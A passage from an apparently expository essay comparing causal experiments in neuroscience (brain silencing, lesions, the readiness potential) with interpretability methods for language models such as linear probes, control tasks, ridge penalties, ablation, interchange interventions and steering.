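But the result does not restore the original view of LIP. Monkeys that weighed the evidence less well should have become less sensitive to it. The effects on sensitivity, however, were inconsistent. All four monkeys did develop a bias against one side, which Jeurissen and colleagues compare to a change in how likely or how valuable that side seemed. LIP could produce such a bias by affecting how the monkey treats each target, without being where the brain adds up the motion. In an earlier experiment, stimulating LIP produced a small bias the other way. Katz and colleagues object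 that the current may have activated connected areas, a problem that also affects stimulation in patients.

Evidence suggests that LIP's accumulator-like rise in activity and the threshold that ends a decision belong to different areas. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, activity in LIP climbed for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey decided. The RP could also depend on another area to determine when it has risen far enough, in which case even a perfect measurement of the rise would not show how high it had to go.

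### When silencing does too much

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a movement depends on a brain area when it does not. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in rats and songbirds in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015).

Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. When the researchers silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, the rats performed much worse and their paw movements became erratic. Yet rats could still do the task 5 to 10 days after the researchers permanently destroyed their motor cortex, so the muscimol result alone does not show that the motor cortex produces the skill. In one rat that went through both procedures, even the weakest dose of the drug disrupted the presses, but ten days after its motor cortex was destroyed, it performed as before. Activating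 the motor cortex with light also disrupted the presses, even though the same light did not make a resting rat move.

When researchers silenced a brain area called Nif in zebra finches, the birds' songs became much like the babbling of young birds within about 20 minutes. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds did not sing for two days, and then sang normally.

To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif and is necessary for singing. In four birds with successful lesions on one side, activity in HVC dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. Many of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds were singing as before. The researchers argue that the sudden loss of Nif's input left HVC with too little excitation, and that HVC's neurons then adjusted until they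 could work without that input. A simulation with such adjustments produced a similar recovery.

Here, HVC recovered a function that Nif had never performed, whereas in the compensation that Jeurissen and colleagues propose, other areas take over what LIP had been doing. The rats' skills also returned in their original form without practice, so they probably had not learned a new way to press the lever.

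Nif is still a cause of normal song by the interventionist standard, because silencing it changes the song. Causal use also requires the output to depend on the information in the activity. Cutting the electricity to a concert hall would stop an orchestra, for example, but the electricity does not carry the tune. Silencing a brain area removes both its information and its general excitation of other areas, so the result does not show which of them the movement needed. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one patch of cortex also changes activity unevenly in the surrounding network, so the experimenter may not know which other neurons were affected.

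The same concern applies to the mouse experiment. The precise timing of the prefrontal effect makes a lasting, general disturbance unlikely, because pulses 300 ms before the missing flash did not impair performance. But a brief disturbance of another area at the critical moment could have the same effect. Researchers could check this by destroying the prefrontal area in trained mice, keeping them away from the task for a week or two, and then testing whether they can still blink on time.

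### A device that makes activity cause a movement

Recorded brain activity clearly causes movement in a brain–machine interface, where a computer reads the activity and uses it to control a device. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man with 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. When a classifier detected that he was trying to close his hand, the device stimulated his forearm muscles and the hand closed around a ball. A tone followed 300 ms later.

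Because the signal passed through a computer, the researchers could separate the man's intention from the movement. In some blocks, they switched off the stimulation, so he intended to close his hand but it did not move. In others, they made his hand close at arbitrary times when he had not tried to close it. He watched a clock like Libet's and reported when he had intended to move, when his hand had moved, or when he had heard the tone.

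When the stimulation moved the participant's hand as he intended, he placed the intention on average 71 ms before the movement. When the stimulation was off and his hand did not move, he placed the intention about 200 ms earlier, relative to when the device would have moved his hand (p = 0.02). W, the reported time of an intention, therefore depended partly on whether a movement followed, which is a further reason to distrust it. However, the trials came in blocks, so he may have learned to expect no movement and formed or attended to the intention differently. The study also had only one participant, who generally placed events about half a second too early.

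In this system, we know that forcing the neural activity to occur would close the hand, because engineers programmed the device to close it when the classifier detects the pattern. But the same rule would work with any activity that a computer can decode. An engineer could connect the device to scalp EEG and let a person's RP close the hand. The RP would then cause movements, but this would not tell us whether it causes them in people without the device. Similarly, the RP turned a light red in Schultze-Kraft's experiment.

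A working interface shows that the activity contains information about the intended movement in a form that another system can use. There is plenty of independent reason to think that the brain itself uses activity in the motor cortex to move the hand, but whether it uses the activity measured as the RP to produce movement is still in question. Noel and colleagues switched the connection between the motor cortex and the muscles on and off, or moved the hand without using that connection, but they did not alter the activity in the motor cortex itself.

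### Changing the readiness potential

None of these stimulation and silencing experiments raised or lowered the activity behind a person's RP and then measured when that person chose to move. Fried and colleagues stimulated the RP's likely source, but the patients were naming pictures at the time. Gärtner and colleagues made the RP larger by making a sound predictable, but this could have affected the timing of presses through people's expectations as well as through the RP.

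A direct test would use Libet's task in patients who already have electrodes near the SMA. At random moments, researchers would slightly increase or decrease activity there with a current too weak to produce an urge or movement by itself. They would have to record from the same neurons to confirm that the activity changed about as much as it does naturally.

If the 2012 accumulator model is right, an increase in activity should often make the next movement happen sooner, and a decrease should make movements less likely for a while. The leak would remove most of either change within a few seconds, so most of the effect should come soon after the current. If the RP were a by-product that plays no part in the timing, neither change should affect when movements happen.

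If a go signal starts the RP, as in the mouse model, interrupting the signal should cancel the movement, while interrupting the later rise should only delay it. This difference would be harder to detect in people than in mice. A mouse that doesn't move in time gets a puff of air in the eye, but a person in Libet's task can move a few seconds later, so a cancelled movement may look like a long delay. A strong interruption would not help distinguish a go signal from an accumulator, because it would also send the accumulator back to its starting level.

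The researchers would have to measure the time from each current to the next movement, and compare those waits with the waits after moments chosen just as randomly when they switched on no current. If they instead sorted the trials by how long before the movement the current came, to see whether it arrived early or late in the RP, they could create a difference that the current did not cause. The current might itself change when the person moves, so they would be sorting the trials by the outcome.

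## What a probe reads from a neural network

Researchers can record every activation in a language model and set any of them to any value, so they routinely run the kind of experiment that nobody has yet done on the RP. They often use a probe to choose which of the thousands of activations to change.

If a layer has activations *a*₁ to *a*_d and a linear probe gives them weights *w*₁ to *w*_d, then

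prediction = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*_d*a*_d + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. Suppose the target, *f*, is a number, such as the year in which a person was born. Training finds the weights that make the following loss as small as possible over n examples:

loss = Σ(prediction − *f*)² + λ(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*_d²).

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second term, a ridge penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary least squares. If the target is a category, such as yes or no, the probe usually converts the weighted sum into a probability, and the loss is high when the probe gives the correct category a low probability.

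Training adjusts the probe's weights only to predict the target well, so the direction they define may not be the one the network uses to represent the target. A probe can score highly by computing the target itself from other information in the activations, or by reading information that the network doesn't use.

### Whether the probe did the work

In one sense, activations contain any information that could be calculated from them. A layer that still records that the text contains "17 × 24" therefore contains the number 408, even if the network has not done the multiplication. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. The probe's success might then come more from its own training than from anything the network has computed.

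Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early language network that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from those numbers. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

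| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it learned the nonsense task almost as well. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, however, so its accuracy could be a misleading measure of how well a layer represents parts of speech. Its accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it as a shortcut.

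The linear probe also scored 96.3% when the layers that combine information from different words had never been trained. High accuracy therefore did not show that those layers had learned anything about grammar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is general, because probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and asking it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional content, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

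Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word only one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the control task is a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, got 74% of the random labels right, only about 20 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

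Researchers still use control tasks, often to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying activations from a given point in a chain of thought would help a model solve a task. Activations from earlier points helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with an AUC about 0.28 higher on average in one model and 0.26 higher in another. Position was a confound here, as the time left until the press was in the breathing dispute, and the study removed it by holding position fixed.

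Even a perfect control task would not show that the network uses what the probe reads, because its later layers might ignore that information.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

The way researchers fit a probe can also make its direction misleading. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this by describing the activations in terms of their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations' values along any two of them are uncorrelated. Activations vary a lot along some principal directions and hardly at all along others. Because the values are uncorrelated, minimizing the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction.

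Take one such direction. Let *z* be an example's position along it and *f* the target, with both measured from their averages. The probe's weight *w* for this direction has to minimise

Σ(*wz* − *f*)² + λ*w*².

At the minimum, a small change in *w* makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative is zero:

2Σ*z*(*wz* − *f*) + 2λ*w* = 0.

Solving for *w* and dividing the top and bottom by n gives

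*w* = covariance of *z* and *f* / (variance of *z* + λ/n).

Nothing in this formula depends on what the network does with the direction. Without a penalty, a direction can also get a large weight simply because its variance is small. Suppose the network uses one direction and ignores another:

| | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight if λ = 0 | Weight if λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction the network uses | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
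| Direction the network ignores | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | 0.005 |

The large weight on the ignored direction makes sense for prediction. Values along that direction typically differ from their average by only 0.01, so even with a weight of 5 they change the prediction by about 0.05. Values along the used direction typically change it by 0.5, so on ordinary inputs the probe's predictions depend mainly on the direction that the network uses.

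But the probe's direction is about 87 degrees away from the used one. If a researcher moves the activations one unit along the probe's direction, the activations move about 0.05 along the used direction, a fortieth of their typical variation there, and almost 1 along the ignored direction, about a hundred times their typical variation there. The network's output would probably change very little, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information. With the penalty, the probe's direction is only about 1 degree away from the used one.

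The ignored direction's covariance with the target might be due to chance. If the true covariance is zero, the covariance in a sample is typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of *z* and *f*. In the example σ_z is 0.01, so with σ_f = 1 and 400 examples, chance would typically produce a covariance of about 0.0005. Dividing by the variance of *z* gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as that variance shrinks.

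Statisticians have long known that least squares is unstable in this way, but they have mostly worried about poor predictions on new data. Testing a probe on new data exposes covariances that arose by chance, but a probe can still pass the test by relying on a direction that carries information about the target in every sample and that the network never uses.

### Testing the directions

Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. One was a small network that other researchers had trained to predict sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to read these three probabilities. They could also calculate exactly what the network should predict for any set of probabilities, so they knew what effect changing the probabilities should have.

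The other network was Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The researchers gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", and trained probes to read the person's year of birth from 4,096 activations at the end of the name. They then replaced the value along the probe's direction in one person's activations with the value from a second person's. If the model uses that direction for the year of birth, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the second person's.

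The probe loss in the table is the average squared error of the probe's predictions. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the network's output after the change and the output it should have given. For comparison, the researchers also used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from the results of interventions rather than from how well the direction predicts.

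| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Small network | Ridge penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small network | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In both networks, the unregularised probe had the lowest probe loss and by far the highest intervention loss. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, which corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades. The ridge probe roughly halved the loss to 7.1, but it did not give full control, as the typical error was still 2.7 decades. Even alignment search left an error of about 2.5 decades.

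The researchers measured these probe losses on the same data they used to fit the probes. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 prompts, an unregularised probe of Llama-2-7B can fit a lot of noise. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the prompts, its loss rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The ridge probe would therefore have done better in an ordinary test on new data. The unregularised probe could still decode the year of birth, since a loss of 0.38 means that it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between people.

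The small network is a stronger case against relying on prediction. The unregularised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on sequences that neither had seen, yet moving the activations along its direction had almost no effect. More than 90% of its squared weight was on a single principal direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, so the activations were practically constant along it. The researchers do not say why this direction covaries with the target at all.

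The ridge probes were fairly close to the directions that alignment search had found, at an angle of 26 degrees in Llama-2-7B and 29 degrees in the small network. The unregularised probes were 85 and 90 degrees away. This is good evidence that the penalty helped in these two cases. The penalty's bias towards high-variance directions does not fully explain the improvement. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe gave little weight to the principal direction with the most variance, which varied about 6,700 times as much as the probe's own direction.

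### What the penalty cannot do

Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss, which first fell as λ increased and then rose. They trained the probes only to predict, but needed interventions to choose among them. Prediction error on the training data could not have guided this choice, because it always rises with λ.

The formula also shows why no value of λ can guarantee the right direction. If the network ignored the direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, the probe would still give that direction a weight of 0.24, because the penalty's effect depends on a direction's variance, not on whether the network uses it. If the network relied on the direction with variance 0.0001, the penalty would almost remove that direction from the probe. A real network could rely on such a small signal, since a later layer can multiply it by a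 large number.

Emneby and colleagues accept that their mathematics shows only that an unregularised probe is unreliable, not that a regularised one finds what the network uses. They also tested only one large language model and only probes that predict numbers, whereas most researchers use probes that predict categories.

### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had found a similar problem more than a decade earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal together with strong interference from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, which leaves the brain signal. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two channels look equally important,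 although the second contains no brain signal.

The empty channel can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the average activity of the first channel differs between two experimental conditions, but that of the second does not. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second helps remove noise from the first. The best decoder gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between the decoder's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

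The empty channel gets its weight because it helps prediction, whereas the ignored direction in the earlier example could get its weight by chance. But the two problems are closely related. If the heartbeat is much stronger than the brain signal, the difference between the channels varies much less than either channel does. The decoder therefore depends on a low-variance direction, which here contains the brain signal. A strong ridge penalty would make this decoder worse.

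Haufe and colleagues recommend calculating an activation pattern, which for a single decoder is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, the pattern is 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second, which correctly shows where the signal is. They also simulated 100 sets of recordings from 64 channels and compared the decoders' weights and activation patterns with the true distribution of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for the weights of an unregularised decoder, 0.76 for weights fitted with a penalty on their squares, and at least 0.96 for the activation patterns. The regularised decoders still gave large weights to channels in a corner that contained no signal.

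The same distinction matters when researchers steer a network, which means adding a direction to its activations to push its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two common choices of direction, the weights of a trained probe and the difference between the average activations for two behaviours. If the two channels were activations, moving along the decoder's weights would lower the second, which a change in the signal never does. Moving along the activation pattern would change only the first, as a change in the signal does. An activation pattern is therefore usually a better guide to what to change, even when the decoder's weights are better for reading the signal.

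The difference between the average activations for two labels is proportional to the covariance of the activations with the label, so it is an activation pattern. The ridge formula also approaches this direction as λ grows, because λ outweighs the variance in the denominator. Cox and colleagues used such a difference to predict yes and no answers, so their probe avoids the extreme weights that least squares can give to directions in which the activations barely vary. It would still include any activity that differed reliably between the two answers, whether or not the model used it.

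### Neurons and directions

Researchers can avoid fitting a direction by studying the network's own neurons. In a language model, a neuron is a unit within a layer that computes a single number, its activation. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that the neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the layer's running total. That fixed list is the neuron's direction, and it does not depend on a researcher's choice of examples or penalty.

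Many researchers had given up on studying single neurons because they seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, directions that combine many neurons would be better units to study.

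In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of it and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, counting positive and negative activations separately. Some responses that seem unrelated have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

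Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic using a different method. They studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output, and tested their interpretations partly by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

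One of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows why it matters to look at the output. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts have little in common, so it is hard to tell what the neuron does only from when it fires. An automatic description based on that information did not mention "John".

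Even a neuron with one clear meaning may have no effect on the model's answer. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If switching off a single neuron has no effect, the model might not use that neuron, or it might have a backup, as the monkeys seemed to have for LIP.

Many activations also have very little effect on a model's output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero, the model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. So a neuron that fires weakly whenever a text mentions Paris could predict that topic well but have almost no influence on what the model writes. However, the 2.9% is an average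 over a lot of text, so some of the weak activations could still affect particular answers.

The result is also consistent with a model depending on many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A researcher who finds one neuron with a clear meaning may therefore have found only a tiny part of what produces the answer.

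Single neurons also seem better for changing a model's behaviour than for predicting it. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output. These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

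## What happens when a network's activations are changed

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction that predicts its answer by changing the activations along that direction and letting the rest of the model run as usual. This comes close to Pearl's do(N), since a computer can make the change exactly. Some changes test whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, and others test whether supplying the feature is enough to produce it. Causal use is a further question, because it concerns what the feature does when nobody intervenes.

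### Removing a feature

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the network and v a direction of length 1. The product h·v is the weighted sum that gives the activations' value along v. The researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

and lets the model finish. The value along v is now zero, while the values along all perpendicular directions stay the same. If the model does worse, it needed something along v, so ablation tests necessity. It may not have needed the information there, however. Ablation also removes any constant push that the feature gives to every answer, much as silencing a brain area removes its general excitation of other areas. Setting the value to its average instead of zero keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between inputs.

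Removing one direction may leave some of the same information in others, so in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed directions in several rounds. In each round, they trained a linear probe to predict a property from what remained and then removed the directions it used. They stopped when a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common category, and then measured how well the model performed its usual task.

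The model was BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. In the main experiment the input also included the word itself, so BERT normally predicted 94% of words correctly. The researchers removed each property from the last layer, just before the prediction. As a control, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
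|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well (always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59%), yet removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did a lot of harm, far more than the control of removing random directions. Grammatical relations (last row) took up 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions did almost as much harm, so most of the drop can't be attributed to losing grammatical information.

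Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance (0.085, p = 0.87), but six properties are too few to rule one out. The result for phrase boundaries still shows that a decodable property can be unnecessary, though only in the last layer and for words BERT can see. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word, or use them in earlier layers.

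The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence of causal use than the overall drop in accuracy. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect this if BERT normally used part of speech to choose between grammatical words and content words.

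### Replacing a feature or adding to it

An interchange intervention gives a feature the value it has on a different input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the activations of one part of the network. She then runs it on the second prompt, but puts the stored activations in place of the ones that part would have produced. If the model answers "Paris", that part probably helps to recall where a landmark is. To exchange only the value along a direction v, she uses

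h′ = h_Colosseum + (h_Eiffel·v − h_Colosseum·v)v.

This tests sufficiency in a limited sense, since the new value is enough to change the answer while everything else still comes from the Colosseum prompt. Barez and colleagues also describe a stricter test, in which researchers replace everything outside the feature and check whether the behaviour survives. Of the methods here, the interchange intervention most directly tests whether the model normally uses the feature, because the model itself produced the inserted value and the researcher can predict which answer should result.

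Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h, giving h′ = h + βv. The researcher chooses β and uses the same value for every input. If the output shifts as expected, the direction can influence the behaviour, which is a kind of sufficiency. But this provides little evidence about how the model normally works, because the model may never produce that much activity along v by itself.

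These methods all need a direction. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns one from interchange interventions, and it controlled Llama-2-7B slightly better than a regularised probe did. The researcher first proposes a variable that the network might compute, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. For any pair of inputs, the proposal implies how the model should answer one if the variable took its value from the other. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the search re-describes the activations along new axes. It assigns some axes to the variable and leaves others for activity that does not affect the output. It then exchanges the values along the variable's axes between the two inputs, measures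 how far the model's answers are from the predicted ones, and adjusts the axes to reduce the error. In the basic method the researcher decides how many axes the variable gets, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number too.

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes as how closely the network's outputs match those of the proposed algorithm after corresponding changes to both. A perfect score means that every intervention has the same effect on both, but the network may not store the variable as a single item. The original study found a perfect match for a variable representing whether one word entails another, yet the matching activity turned out to be separate representations of the two words' identities.

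The search tests the same thing as an ordinary interchange intervention. But its result is weaker evidence about what the network normally uses, because the search tries many directions and keeps the one that works best.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Most probes combine many features, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When they told the model to give wrong answers to questions on topics such as cities, inventors and translations, the probe still distinguished true statements from false ones at layer 20, with an AUC of 0.98.

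The experiment used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, h, as a sum of directions from a long list, using only a few of them for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature, and the list in this experiment had 16,384 of them. If feature i has direction d_i and activation f_i, then h is approximately the sum of all the f_i d_i, and the probe's reading w·h is approximately the sum of all the f_i(w·d_i).

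Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One used the size of w·d_i, which measures how strongly the probe responds to a feature. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed three groups of features by subtracting f_i d_i from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists ("shared" features) flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so its output remained sensible. The shared features' larger effect was not due to a larger change in the activations.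 The 16 features that the probe weighted most made up 13.9% of the activations' size, compared with 5.7% for 16 shared features, yet removing the probe's 16 flipped fewer answers.

The 27% figure is near the top of the range. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked ones pushed answers the other way. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only features, but by a much smaller margin (12.2% versus 8.5%).

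Selecting features by how sensitive the output is to them does not guarantee that removing them will change the output, so the test is not circular. Removing the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. A model can be very sensitive to a feature that is hardly ever active, and removing such a feature changes almost nothing. Choosing features that the probe also reads seems to have helped exclude such features.

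Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and removing 16 features chosen for both their weight in the probe and their activity flipped 17.6%, so the experiment does not show that the probe was reading something irrelevant. The researchers' conclusion is therefore narrower than their title suggests: the size of a feature's weight in the probe poorly predicts its effect on the model, partly because the weight does not reflect how active the feature is. They had already excluded another accurate probe because its most important features changed with the strength of the regularisation penalty.

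We should also be careful about calling the removed information "truth". In a test on 800 statements, the model first answered "True" to 710. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of these answers to "False" and four others from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so at least 70 of the 86 changes were on true statements. The features may carry information about truth. Alternatively, a model told to lie may have been less confident when it answered "True" to a true statement, so a constant push towards "False" would have flipped those answers first. Setting the features to their averages would help distinguish these explanations.

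Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied one model, one layer, one sparse autoencoder and one task with one-word answers. Their result shows that a probe's weights can mislead, but not how often.

### Near-perfect probes in two models

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probing with ablation in models trained on both text and images. The questions contained only text. Some were about whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, and others were about the value of a logical expression.

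Probes that read all the activations distinguished the two kinds of question at every layer, with 100% accuracy in the model Chameleon-7B and at least 99.9% in another model, BAGEL. This was partly because the questions use different words, such as "left" in one kind and "True" in the other.

The researchers ablated the direction between a model's average representation of text and its average representation of images. Removing this direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on the navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logical ones by 5.6. BAGEL has separate routes for understanding images and for generating them. Removing 30% of the activity along the direction for the understanding route hurt accuracy on logical questions 7.3 points more than on spatial ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

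So the probes' near-perfect accuracy did not indicate which model would show a selective effect, or that the effect in Chameleon-7B would appear at layer 5. But the contrast between the models is hard to interpret, because the ablation was less complete in BAGEL. The probes read thousands of dimensions, while the ablation changed only one, which it removed completely in Chameleon-7B but only partly in BAGEL. A probe limited to the ablated direction scored 100% at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B and at most 74% in the late layers of BAGEL. BAGEL also showed a selective effect when the researchers used the direction for its generation route, with accuracy falling 16.8 points more on spatial questions than on logical ones. The null result therefore applies only to the one direction tested and does not show that BAGEL uses no such directions.

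The Chameleon-7B result passed a strict test with random directions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the same amount of activity along 20 random directions in the first eight layers, none produced as large a difference between the tasks.

But the ablation may have disrupted how the model answers this kind of question as well as, or instead of, its spatial reasoning. The intact model got only 41 to 47% of navigation questions right in different runs, so a drop of 27.6 points leaves it below 20%. A model that had lost track of the route could still guess yes or no and be right about half the time. Many of the replies were therefore probably either invalid or biased towards the wrong answer. Counting invalid replies separately, as the truth-probe experiment did, would help settle what the ablation disrupted.

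### Effects that the intervention creates

Steering can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use, just as an electric current applied to the brain can move a limb. A large β makes this more likely because it may push the activations to values that never occur on ordinary inputs. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring how much the activations normally vary along the direction and keeping β within that range.

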